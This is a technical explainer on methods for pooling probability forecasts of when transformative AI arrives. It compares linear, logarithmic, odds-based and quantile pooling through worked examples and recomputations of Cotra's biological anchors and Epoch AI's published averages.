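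The result does not contradict the mixture reading, because their assumptions differ. Under the mixture reading, one model is right and the others are wrong, so the wrong ones are not calibrated. In the theorem, every model is calibrated given its own information, but the linear pool does not make full use of the differences in that information.

The extra width is useful if the models are overconfident, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pooling has worked so well in practice. If the models are already too wide, no choice of weights can fix the pool, because it is always at least as dispersed as its least dispersed member. For example, if the truth follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and two models forecast the same mean with variances of 2 and 3, every weighted average of the two forecasts is too wide, with a variance of at least 2.

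The linear pool doesn't reliably correct overconfidence either. Wang and colleagues describe research finding that the pool's calibration depends on the number of forecasts, how overconfident each is and how much they disagree about location. Overconfident forecasts that resemble each other can produce an overconfident pool. For example, Cotra's and Davidson's models share a requirement distribution and, according to Astral Codex Ten, both underestimated the growth of effective compute. They give probabilities of 8% and about 13% for arrival by 2030, so no weighting of the two can give more than about 13%.

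Forecasters of weather or inflation can measure a linear pool's underconfidence by comparing hundreds of past forecasts with outcomes. They can estimate the weights from that record, then narrow the pool or drop the forecasts with extreme means. Transformative AI arrives once at most, so arrival-date models have no such record, and any correction for underconfidence rests on an argument about what information the models contain.

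Schulz and Lerch cite proofs that, under several standard scoring rules, the linear pool scores at least as well as its members do on average, a guarantee that requires no track record. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. For arrival by year 15, the fast model gives 95.2%, the slow model 6.7% and the pool 51.0%. If AI has arrived by then, the models score 0.002 and 0.870, an average of 0.436, and the pool scores 0.240. If it has not, the models average 0.455 and the pool scores 0.260. In both cases, though, one of the models scores much better than the pool.

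### The linear pool inside biological anchors

The weighted average in biological anchors is a linear pool with mixture weights. Each weight is Cotra's probability that the true minimum requirement is distributed roughly as the corresponding hypothesis predicts. The medians below are for 2020 algorithms.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight on it and all cheaper ones |
|---|---|---|---|
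| Human lifetime | 5% | about 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | about 10³¹ | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | about 3×10³³ | 35% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | about 3×10³⁴ | 65% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | about 10³⁸ | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | about 10⁴¹ | 90% |

The variance split applies to exponents as well as years. If we take the medians as rough centres and rescale the six weights to add up to 1, the disagreement between hypotheses gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, before counting any uncertainty within each hypothesis. That is about six years of progress at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra expected.

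To exclude requirements that companies could already have met, Cotra ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar, and partly discounted values up to 10²⁷ before mixing the distributions. This cut about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's. Each distribution then has to be rescaled to 100%, but a hypothesis that loses probability this way also becomes less credible, so its weight in the mixture should fall too. If two hypotheses start at 50% each and one loses 30% of its probability, their weights should become 0.35/0.85 ≈ 41% and 0.50/0.85 ≈ 59%. Cotra made this correction by judgement when she set the final weights.

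All the hypotheses share one projection of hardware prices and spending, but algorithmic progress lowers their requirements at different speeds, halving them every three years under the short-horizon hypothesis and every two under the medium-horizon one. Under each hypothesis, the probability of arrival by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that is affordable by then. Suppose that in some year the affordable run covers all of the lifetime distribution, 80% of the short-horizon one, 50% of genome, 40% of medium-horizon, 10% of long-horizon and none of evolution. Multiplying each share by its hypothesis's weight and adding the results gives a pooled probability of 5 + 16 + 5 + 12 + 1.5 + 0 = 39.5%. The remaining 10% of the weight, for requirements beyond all six hypotheses, adds nothing to this total.

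Each hypothesis has its own arrival-date curve, and Cotra's forecast is the linear pool of those curves, so the effect of different weights is easy to calculate. Cotra put 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute, but could see how someone might choose about a third. With that weight, her 47% probability of arrival by 2050 falls to about 47 × 0.33/0.80 ≈ 19%, assuming the five hypotheses up to long-horizon keep their relative weights and the evolution hypothesis adds almost nothing by then.

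## Logarithmic pooling of densities and of odds

Analysts use the names "logarithmic pooling" and "geometric pooling" for two different methods. The density log pool takes the geometric mean of the models' densities, while the odds pool takes the geometric mean of their odds at each date. The two methods give different answers, with medians about three years apart in the two-model example.

### The density log pool

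If the models have densities f₁(t) to fₙ(t) and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the density log pool is

f(t) = c × f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ

The constant c rescales the result so that it totals 1. Taking logarithms, ln f(t) equals the weighted average of the models' ln fᵢ(t), plus ln c.

The rescaling is necessary because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean of the same numbers. The ordinary mean of the densities is the linear pool, which totals 1, so the geometric mean totals less than 1 whenever the models differ. Statisticians usually assume without proof that a suitable c exists. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018) proved that the total is finite for any finite number of models. The total must also be above zero, so some dates must have a positive density under every model.

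At year 12 of the two-model example, the fast model's density is 10.6% per year and the slow model's is 0.79%, so their geometric mean is 2.9%. Over all dates, the geometric means add up to 0.296, so c is 1/0.296 ≈ 3.37 and the pooled density at year 12 is 9.8%.

The logarithmic pool of normal densities is also normal, because the logarithm of a normal density is a quadratic function of the date and an average of quadratics is another quadratic. Finding the pool therefore only requires calculating its mean and variance.

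- Its precision (the inverse of the variance) is the weighted average of the models' precisions, 0.5/9 + 0.5/100 = 0.0606. The standard deviation is therefore √(1/0.0606) ≈ 4.1 years.
- Its mean is the average of the models' means, weighted by precision, which is (0.0556 × 10 + 0.005 × 30)/0.0606 ≈ 11.7 years.

The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 6.4, 11.7 and 16.9 years. The fast model has eleven times the slow model's precision, so it has about 92% of the influence on the mean despite the equal weights.

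Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, use coins to explain what weights of one half do. Two people start with the same beliefs about how biased a coin is. One sees 70 heads in 100 flips and the other sees 30 heads in a separate 100. The density log pool of their updated beliefs is exactly what either of them would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 flips. This matches the proportion of heads in the combined 200 flips but uses only half of the evidence. Raising both weights to 1 would count all 200 flips, but it would double-count any flips that both people had seen. In the two-model example, weights of 1 leave the mean at 11.7 years and cut the standard deviation from 4.1 years to 2.9.

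The logarithmic score of a forecast is the logarithm of the density it gave to the date on which the event happened, and higher scores are better. For the density log pool, ln f(t) is the average of the models' log densities plus ln c, so in the example the pool's score is higher than the models' average score by ln 3.37 ≈ 1.2, whatever the arrival date. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, showed that each scoring rule has a matching pooling rule with a constant advantage of this kind. The linear pool is the match for the Brier score.

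The guarantee does not ensure a good score, because the average can be very low. If AI arrives in year 30, the fast model scores −24.2 and the slow one −3.2, an average of −13.7. The density log pool scores −12.5. The linear pool would score −3.9, although it has no constant advantage over the average under this score.

### The odds pool

The odds pool works with cumulative probabilities. At each date t, it sets

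ln[F(t)/(1 − F(t))] = w₁ ln[F₁(t)/(1 − F₁(t))] + … + wₙ ln[Fₙ(t)/(1 − Fₙ(t))]

The analyst then converts the pooled log-odds back into a probability. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, interprets the result as the belief of a hypothetical expert. If the real experts all start with the same log-odds, the hypothetical expert starts there too and receives evidence as strong as the average of what they received.

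The rule treats each date separately, but the results always fit together into one curve. The proof takes four steps.

1. A model's cumulative probability never falls as the date moves later.
2. Log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so each model's log-odds never fall either.
3. A sum of functions that never fall, with non-negative weights, never falls.
4. Converting log-odds back into probabilities keeps their order, so the pooled cumulative probability never falls.

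At very early dates, every model's probability approaches 0, and so does the pooled probability. At very late dates, the pooled probability approaches 1 if no model assigns any probability to AI never arriving.

This proof also works with functions other than log-odds. Gneiting and Ranjan describe a family of rules that transform the cumulative probabilities, average them and transform the average back, using any continuous function that always rises or always falls. If the function goes to infinity at 0 or 1, as log-odds do, they require every model's curve to rise throughout the same range of dates.

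In the two-model example, the pooled median is the date at which the two log-odds cancel out. This happens when the fast model's probability of arrival equals the slow model's probability of no arrival yet. The date must then be as many standard deviations above the fast mean as it is below the slow mean:

(t − 10)/3 = (30 − t)/10, so t = 190/13 ≈ 14.6 years

By then the fast model gives a 93.8% chance of arrival and the slow model 6.2%. These also average 50%, so the linear pool has the same median as the odds pool. This always holds for two equally weighted models. The odds pool's 10th and 90th percentiles are 9.2 and 18.7 years.

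| Years from forecast date | Fast | Slow | Density log pool | Odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| 15 | 95.2% | 6.7% | 79.5% | 54.4% |
| 20 | 99.96% | 15.9% | 98.0% | 95.4% |

The density log pool gives a 5.1% probability of arrival by year 5, more than either model gives. The odds pool can't give a higher probability than both models, because an average of log-odds always lies between the lowest and the highest.

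### Why the two rules disagree

Both rules use the same formula, but on different sets of outcomes. For any one date, the odds pool divides the future into "arrival by then" and "no arrival by then". At year 15, the models' probabilities of arrival are 95.2% and 6.7%, with a geometric mean of 25.2%. Their probabilities of no arrival are 4.8% and 93.3%, with a geometric mean of 21.1%. These means add up to 46.3%, so the odds pool rescales the probability of arrival to 25.2/46.3 = 54.4%. The density log pool divides the future into infinitely many thin slices of time and rescales their geometric means together.

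Neyman's weather example shows that the pooled probability can depend on how the outcomes are divided. One forecaster gives sunshine 60%, cloud 36% and rain 4%, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric means, after rescaling, are 75%, 15% and 10%. If the same forecasters had answered only "sunny or not?", their odds would have been 1.5 and 3, with a geometric mean of 2.12, and the pooled probability of sunshine would have been 68% instead of 75%.

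As Pettigrew and Weisberg put it, an analyst can define the geometric pool only over a specified partition, meaning a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen. The probability of arrival by year 10 in the two-model example depends heavily on that list, even though the models and the weights stay the same:

| Division of the future | Pooled probability by year 10 |
|---|---|
| Before and after year 10 | 13.2% |
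| Before year 10, years 10 to 20, after year 20 | 27.6% |
| Five-year periods up to year 30, then all later dates | 32.5% |
| Infinitely thin slices (density log pool) | 34.2% |

Dividing an outcome can only shrink its share before rescaling. Suppose that one model gives the two parts of an outcome probabilities a₁ and a₂, and another gives them b₁ and b₂. Then

√(a₁b₁) + √(a₂b₂) ≤ √((a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂))

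Squaring both sides and cancelling leaves 2√(a₁b₂ × a₂b₁) ≤ a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, which holds, again, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The two sides are equal only if both models divide the outcome's probability in the same proportions.

The fast model puts nearly all of its probability after year 10 before year 20, while the slow model puts only a seventh of it there. Splitting the period after year 10 at year 20 therefore lowers its unscaled geometric mean from 0.699 to 0.280, and splitting it into thin slices lowers it to 0.195. The figure for the years before 10 falls only from 0.107 to 0.101, so arrival by year 10 gets a much larger share of the total.

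So the density log pool gives an earlier date than the odds pool in this example because it penalises disagreement about exactly when AI arrives, and most of that disagreement is about later dates. Neither rule has the marginalisation property. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) compares pooling rules and lists only three kinds with this property: the linear pool, its close relatives, and trivial rules such as copying one expert.

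### Mennen's three events

The best-known objection to averaging log-odds comes from Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen. One expert gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, another gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and a third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. The experts' odds for A are 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is about 0.48, which corresponds to a probability of 32.5%. By symmetry, B and C also get 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to about 97%, although one of the events must happen. Averaging the probabilities gives each event exactly one third.

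The events could also be periods of years. Let A be arrival before 2035, B arrival between 2035 and 2050, and C arrival after 2050, with three compute models in place of the experts. The odds pool is still a valid distribution because it pools only the probabilities of arrival *by* each date. It gives 32.5% for arrival by 2035. For arrival by 2050, the models give 75%, 75% and 50%, or odds of 3, 3 and 1, which pool to 67.5%. Arrival between 2035 and 2050 therefore gets about 35%, and the three periods add up to 100%.

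But an analyst who pools the odds of B directly gets 32.5% for the same period. The curve also gives the middle period a higher probability than the other two, although the three models' forecasts, taken together, are symmetric across the periods. The odds pool avoids Mennen's contradiction only because the analyst never pools the odds of a period directly.

Some commenters replied that the analyst should rescale the three figures to add up to 1. One argued that the figures break no rule of probability until the analyst takes into account that the events exclude each other and cover every possibility. Rescaling adds that information to the calculation.

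Mennen answered that the probability of A would then depend on which other questions the experts had answered. A gets 32.5% if they answer only about A, and 33.3% if they also answer about B and C. Adding the questions about B and C can raise A's probability but never lower it, yet a forecaster who knows in advance that new information will raise a probability should raise it now. The inequality above shows that Mennen is right about the direction, because dividing "not A" into B and C shrinks its unscaled share and leaves A's unchanged. Similarly, asking whether AI will arrive before or after year 20 more than doubles the pooled probability of arrival by year 10 in the two-model example, from 13.2% to 27.6%.

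The density log pool partly avoids this objection, because the analyst chooses the finest division of time in advance and calculates everything else from it. However, the pool requires a full density from every model, and its probability for a decade cannot be calculated from the models' probabilities for that decade alone.

The problem also returns as soon as the models forecast something besides the date. Suppose that two models each give a 50% chance that AI arrives early, and each also forecasts whether the compute requirement is low or high:

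| | Early, low | Early, high | Late, low | Late, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 45% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Model 2 | 5% | 45% | 25% | 25% |
| Geometric mean | 15% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| After rescaling | 18.75% | 18.75% | 31.25% | 31.25% |

Both models give a 50% probability of early arrival, and pooling the dates alone also gives 50%. Pooling all four outcomes gives 37.5%, because the models assign the same probabilities to the late outcomes but different probabilities to the early ones. An analyst forecasting the date therefore has to decide whether to include the requirement in the calculation.

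Pooling the joint densities of requirement and growth logarithmically does have one advantage, which is that it preserves independence. If the two are independent in every model, each joint density is a density for the requirement times a density for growth. Raising these products to powers and multiplying them gives another product of that form, so the two are also independent in the pool. A linear pool usually makes them dependent.

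### Years or log-years

The density log pool depends on how the analyst groups dates, but if the weights add up to 1, it does not depend on whether time is measured in years or log-years. This holds even though equal intervals in years are not equal in log-years, where the step from 5 to 10 years is as long as the step from 20 to 40.

Take a thin slice of time of width Δ around date t. Model i gives it a probability of about fᵢ(t) × Δ, and the weighted geometric mean is

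(f₁(t)Δ)^w₁ × … × (fₙ(t)Δ)^wₙ = Δ × f₁(t)^w₁ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ

The powers of Δ add up to 1, so the width of the slice appears once, as it does in any probability. The analyst can therefore make early slices narrower than later ones without changing the pooled density. This holds only for thin slices, so a table of decades and a table with log-spaced periods will generally give different answers.

The same algebra works for a change of units. If u = ln t, a model's density per unit of u is t × fᵢ(t), because one unit of log-time around date t covers about t years. The weighted geometric mean of these densities is t^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × f₁(t)^w₁ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ. When the weights add up to 1, this is t times the original geometric mean, which is the original pool expressed in log-years, with the same constant c. The same holds when converting FLOP to dates if affordable compute follows one known rising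 path.

If the weights don't sum to 1, the result depends on the scale used to measure time. When both models in the example have a weight of 1, pooling in log-years and converting back to years leaves an extra factor of t. This factor shifts probability towards later dates and moves the mean from 11.7 years to about 12.4. An analyst who multiplies the densities without weights therefore has to justify measuring time in years rather than log-years.

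The odds pool needs no such proof, because arrival by 2050 is the same event on any time scale.

### The veto

Because the density log pool is a product, it is zero at any date where one model's density is exactly zero, however small that model's weight and however much probability the others give. In the odds pool, a cumulative probability of 0 from one model has log-odds of minus infinity and forces the pool to 0, while a cumulative probability of 1 forces it to 1. If one model gives 0 and another gives 1 at the same date, the odds pool is undefined.

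Letting one expert veto an outcome is sometimes reasonable. In another of Neyman's examples, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under bed 1 and finds nothing, and another looks under bed 2 and finds nothing. Each gives the bed they checked 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. The linear pool gives bed 3 about 50%, and the log pool gives it 94.6%, which is much closer to what the two searches imply. A compute model could provide similar evidence against a date, for instance if no chip factory could produce enough hardware before then.

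Log pooling is risky when a forecast assigns a low probability because of an oversight. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* describes the trade-off between the two methods for systems that combine several sensors to track moving objects. Log pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, where a sensor fails to pick up a real object, and linear pooling is more sensitive to false alarms. For arrival dates, a missed detection would be a model's author failing to consider a cheaper route to transformative AI.

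Zeros often arise because a model rules out arrival before some year. A compute model does this if even its smallest allowed compute requirement exceeds what its spending projection can pay for before that year. Suppose the slow model in the example rules out the first 15 years and spreads its probability over later dates in the original proportions. The fast model gives a 95.2% chance of arrival by year 15, but the odds pool now gives 0%, rising to 45% by year 16. The density log pool also puts no probability before year 15, and its median moves from 11.7 to 16.8 years. The linear pool still puts 47.6% on the first 15 years, because the fast model has half the weight.

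The reverse can happen at late dates. Epoch AI's older conditional curves for the Direct Approach, which reach exactly 100% in 2100, would force the odds pool to 100% in that year, even if every other model gave 80%.

Zeros and ones can also come from rounding:

- **Published percentages.** A table that says 0% may mean anything below 0.5%. If another model gives 50% by the same date, the equal-weight odds pool is anywhere from 0% to 6.6%. The linear pool is between 25% and 25.25%.
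- **Simulation runs.** The fast model gives about a 0.003% chance of arrival after year 22. With 10,000 runs, there is a 73% chance that none of them is later than that. The simulated curve then reaches exactly 100% by year 22 and forces the odds pool to 100%, although the exact figure is 98.9%. A density estimated by counting runs in each year is zero wherever there are no runs, which vetoes every later date in the density log pool.
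- **Computer arithmetic.** Standard software stores a number within about 10⁻¹⁶ of 1 as exactly 1. The fast model's cumulative probability gets that close by year 35, and calculating its odds then means dividing by zero. Analysts can avoid this by calculating the small probability of no arrival directly instead of subtracting from 1.

The usual remedy for all of these is clipping, which replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor, and any probability above 1 minus the floor with that limit. Clipping never reverses the order of two probabilities, so the odds pool still produces a curve that never falls. It turns a veto into a large penalty, whose size depends on the floor the analyst chooses. For the slow model with a hard earliest date, the odds pool gives 31% by year 15 with a floor of 1%, and 12% with a floor of 0.1%.

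Mennen makes a related complaint about extreme but nonzero forecasts. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a single unreliable source can't move an average of many probabilities very far, but log-odds are unbounded, so one source can move their average by any amount. For example, pooling the odds of a 50% forecast and a 1% forecast with equal weights gives 9.1%, while replacing the 1% with 0.01% gives 1.0%. Compute models are rarely accurate enough in their tails to distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 0.01%.

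Clipping also affects the ends of the curve. With a floor of 1% for every model, the pooled curve starts at 1% on the forecast date and levels off at 99%, which leaves a 1% chance that AI never arrives, although none of the models included that possibility. An alternative that also works for densities is to mix each model with a little of a very wide distribution before pooling. If each model in the example gives 1% of its weight to an even spread over the next 100 years, the slow model with the hard earliest date has a 0.15% chance of arrival by year 15, and the odds pool gives about 14%. No date within the century then has zero density, but the width of the extra distribution and its 1% share are still guesses, and they affect the pooled forecast for the early years.

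## How the rule changes the median and the tails

The linear pool, the density log pool and the odds pool all average probabilities in some form. Quantile averaging averages dates instead, and in the two-model example it gives the latest median of the four rules.

### Quantile averaging

Let Qᵢ(u) be the date at which model i reaches a cumulative probability of u. The quantile average reaches u at

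Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u)

In the two-model example, the fast model reaches 10% in year 6.2 and the slow model in year 17.2, so the equal-weight pool reaches 10% in year 11.7. The medians of 10 and 30 years average to 20.0, and the 90th percentiles of 13.8 and 42.8 years average to 28.3.

The pool of two normal distributions is also normal. A normal model reaches probability u at μ + σz, where z depends only on u (it is 1.28 for 90%). Averaging these points across the two models gives 20 + 6.5z, which describes a normal distribution with a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 6.5. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, call this shape preservation, and it holds for any family of distributions that differ only in centre and width. They point out that this can be a drawback, because the pool keeps the normal shape even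 if a modeller chose it for convenience.

Each date simulated from the linear pool comes from one model or the other. To simulate a date from the quantile average, an analyst draws one random number u between 0 and 1, finds the date at which each model's cumulative probability reaches u, and averages the two dates.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two pools always have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance. The variance result follows from three steps:

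1. The standard deviation of an average of two quantities is never larger than the average of their standard deviations. Here that is (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5, so the quantile average has a variance of at most 42.25.
2. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, which is (9 + 100)/2 = 54.5.
3. The variance of the linear pool is that 54.5 plus the variance of the models' means, which brings it to 154.5.

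*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the comparison beyond variance to a wider class of measures of spread. It finds that the linear pool is usually more spread out, although its appendix gives a constructed exception.

Quantile averaging also depends on the scale used to measure time, unlike the other three rules when the weights add up to 1. Averaging medians of 10 and 30 years gives a pooled median of 20 years, while averaging their logarithms gives √(10 × 30) ≈ 17.3 years. Neither scale is obviously right for arrival dates.

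### Four rules, two models

| Rule | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of arrival after year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7.3 | 14.6 | 38.4 | 25.0% |
| Density log pool | 6.4 | 11.7 | 16.9 | below 0.001% |
| Odds pool | 9.2 | 14.6 | 18.7 | below 0.001% |
| Quantile averaging | 11.7 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 6.2% |

The medians range from 11.7 to 20.0 years with the same models and the same weights. Each is a weighted average of the two models' centres, 10 and 30, and the rules differ in how much they reward a narrow forecast:

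- Quantile averaging ignores width, so each model has half of the influence on the median.
- In the linear pool and the odds pool, influence is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. The fast model has 10/13 of it, or 77%.
- In the density log pool, influence is inversely proportional to the variance, which gives the fast model 92%.

If both models had a standard deviation of 5 years, all four rules would give a median of 20 years, and their results would differ only in width. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles would run from 5.8 to 34.2 years in the linear pool and from 15.5 to 24.5 in the odds pool. The density log pool and quantile averaging would give the same curve, with a range of 13.6 to 26.4. In this example, the rules give different medians only because the models' standard deviations differ.

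The tails differ because the linear pool keeps each model's late dates at half their original probability, while quantile averaging averages the slow model's late dates with the fast model's much earlier ones. The slow model gives a 50% chance of arrival after year 30, which the linear pool reduces to 25% and quantile averaging to 6.2%. Fakoor and colleagues show that the density of the quantile average at probability u is the harmonic mean (the inverse of the average of the inverses) of the models' densities at the same u. At the medians, the models' densities are 13.3% and 4.0% per year, so the quantile average's density is 6.1% per year.

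The odds pool and the density log pool nearly eliminate the late tail. By year 30 the fast model, which has a standard deviation of 3 years, gives odds of about 77 billion to 1 in favour of arrival, while the slow model gives even odds. The geometric mean is about 280,000 to 1, so arrival by then is almost certain under the odds pool. Normal distributions exaggerate this effect because their tails fall off very quickly. The compute models have longer tails, which soften it.

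Averaging dates can also make a pool too confident when the forecasters are themselves overconfident. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) averaged the quantiles of expert forecasts from 49 studies and tested whether outcomes fell within the pooled ranges as often as they should have. The quantile average failed the test at the 5% level in 28 studies. If the pools had been well calibrated, chance would have produced two or three failures.

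An analyst who finds the linear pool too wide and the quantile average too narrow can use Taylor and Meng's method, which averages the cumulative curves along a sloping line, between the linear pool's vertical averaging and the quantile average's horizontal averaging. The slope doesn't change the mean, and the variance is always lower than the linear pool's. For bell curves of equal width, the variance rises steadily as the line steepens. However, Taylor and Meng choose the slope from past accuracy, and there is no such record for arrival dates.

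### When the linear pool and the odds pool share a median

The equal medians of the linear pool and the odds pool follow from the equal weights. At the linear pool's median, F₁ and F₂, the two cumulative probabilities, average one half:

F₁ + F₂ = 1

At the odds pool's median, the geometric mean of the odds is 1, so the product of the odds is 1 as well:

F₁F₂ = (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − F₁ − F₂ + F₁F₂. The F₁F₂ terms cancel, leaving F₁ + F₂ = 1. Both pools therefore reach 50% on the same date, whatever the shapes of the curves. This happens because the log-odds of any two probabilities that add up to 100%, such as 30% and 70%, are equal and opposite.

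Unequal weights break the symmetry:

| Weight on the fast model | Median, linear pool | Median, odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.6 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 40% | 20.3 | 15.9 |

Lowering the fast model's weight from 50% to 40% moves the odds pool's median by 1.3 years and the linear pool's by 5.7 years. The linear pool's median moves further because it crosses a stretch of low probability between two humps, which the odds pool doesn't have.

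The result also fails when a third model is added, even with equal weights. Suppose the third model falls between the other two, with a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 5. The linear pool then has a median of 18.5 years, and the odds pool has a median of 16.0. At year 16, the log-odds are 3.76 for the fast model, −1.31 for the middle model and −2.43 for the slow model. They add up to almost zero, so the odds pool gives a probability of about 50%. The corresponding probabilities are 97.7%, 21.2% and 8.1%, so the linear pool gives their average, 42.3%.

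### Pooling the three compute forecasts

The two pooling rules can differ less on the three compute models. The models' forecasts date from 2020 to 2023, and their linear pool gives a 58.0% probability of arrival by 2050 and 82.3% by 2100.

For the odds pool in 2050, the calculation is:

- The odds are 47/53 = 0.887 for biological anchors, 70/30 = 2.333 for the Direct Approach and 57/43 = 1.326 for the compute-centric model.
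- Their product is 2.743, and its cube root is 1.400.
- Odds of 1.400 correspond to a probability of 1.400/2.400 = 58.3%.

For 2100, probabilities of 78%, 80% and 89% give odds of 3.545, 4 and 8.091. The cube root of their product, 114.7, is 4.86, so the odds pool gives a probability of 82.9%.

| | By 2030 (two models) | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10.5% | 58.0% | 82.3% |
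| Odds pool | 10.2% | 58.3% | 82.9% |

The pooled figures in the 2030 column use only biological anchors (8%) and the compute-centric model (13%), because Hadshar's run gives no figure for the Direct Approach in that year. If the missing figure were 20%, the linear pool of all three would give 13.7% and the odds pool 12.9%. If it were 40%, the linear pool would give 20.3% and the odds pool 17.0%. Changing the missing figure from 20% to 40% would therefore move either pool more than switching between the two rules would.

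Linear interpolation between the published points puts the median of both pools between 2044 and 2045. Quantile averaging, which here takes the mean of the three published medians (2052, 2036 and 2043), gives late 2043. It cannot give a 90th percentile from these inputs because the 90% date for at least two of the models is an unspecified year after 2100.

The rules agree so closely because all the probabilities being pooled are moderate, or close to one another. Log-odds rise almost in a straight line through the middle of the probability range, so averaging them there is much like averaging the probabilities themselves. Near 0 and 1 they rise steeply:

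| Two forecasts, equal weights | Linear pool | Odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| 10% and 68% | 39.0% | 32.7% |
| 1% and 82% | 41.5% | 17.7% |
| 0.1% and 50% | 25.1% | 3.1% |

For two equally weighted forecasts between 10% and 90%, the linear and logarithmic pools differ by at most about 6 percentage points, when the forecasts are 10% and 68% (or, by symmetry, 90% and 32%). If the forecasts can be anywhere between 1% and 99%, the difference can reach 24 points. The choice of rule therefore matters little for years in which every model gives a moderate probability, but it does matter for the next few years, when a slow model may give 1% or less, and for the far future, when a fast model gives a probability close to 100%.

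### Epoch AI's two averages

In its 2023 review of timelines, Epoch AI chose the rule to suit the kind of forecast, using the linear pool for five explicit models and the odds pool for five judgment-based forecasts. Eight staff members weighted the models by how likely they thought each one's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and the forecasters and groups by how likely they thought each was to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch then averaged the eight sets of weights.

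Besides biological anchors, the models were:

- semi-informative priors, which estimates the chance of success from how long researchers have worked on AI without it;
- a model of phase transitions, based on how often the economy has moved to a much more productive form;
- an insights model, which extrapolates the pace of past discoveries;
- a model of whole brain emulation, meaning the detailed simulation of a human brain.

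| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Insights | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| **Linear pool, as published** | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
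| **Linear pool, recomputed** | | 6.3% | 28.9% | 51.1% | |
| **Odds pool, recomputed** | | 5.8% | 24.2% | 51.0% | |

The recomputed rows use only the percentages and weights in the table. For 2050, the linear pool is 0.50 × 47 + 0.28 × 11 + 0.16 × 8 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.03 × 25 = 28.9%. The log-odds of the same five probabilities are −0.12, −2.09, −2.44, −2.44 and −1.10. Their weighted average is −1.14, which corresponds to a probability of 24.2%.

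The published row differs by two or three points because Epoch pooled its fitted gamma curves instead of the percentages. The published 8% for 2030 cannot come from pooling the table's percentages, since no model gives more than 8% and models with half the weight give less. The fitted curve for biological anchors would account for the difference if it reached about 11% by 2030 instead of 8%. The weights also contribute a little, because the eight individual weights for biological anchors average 0.52, not the printed 0.50. Using the individual weights throughout raises the 2050 probability to 29.6%.

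Biological anchors has half the weight and a median of 2052, but the pooled median is 2089, 37 years later. The three models with medians after 2100 have 47% of the weight between them, which helps push the published 90th percentile out to 3022.

The judgment-based forecasts agree much more closely. They include AI Impacts' 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers, the forecasting platform Metaculus as of October 2022, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records:

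| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Cotra's 2022 update | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| **Odds pool, as published** | | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |
| **Odds pool, recomputed** | | 23.6% | 57.3% | 87.7% | |
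| **Linear pool, recomputed** | | 24.3% | 57.2% | 85.1% | |

The published 90th percentile is 2107. Switching to the linear pool changes little before 2100, when Cotra's 97% raises the odds pool by 2.5 points relative to the linear one. The published medians, 2089 and 2045, therefore differ almost entirely because the groups of forecasts disagree, not because Epoch used two rules.

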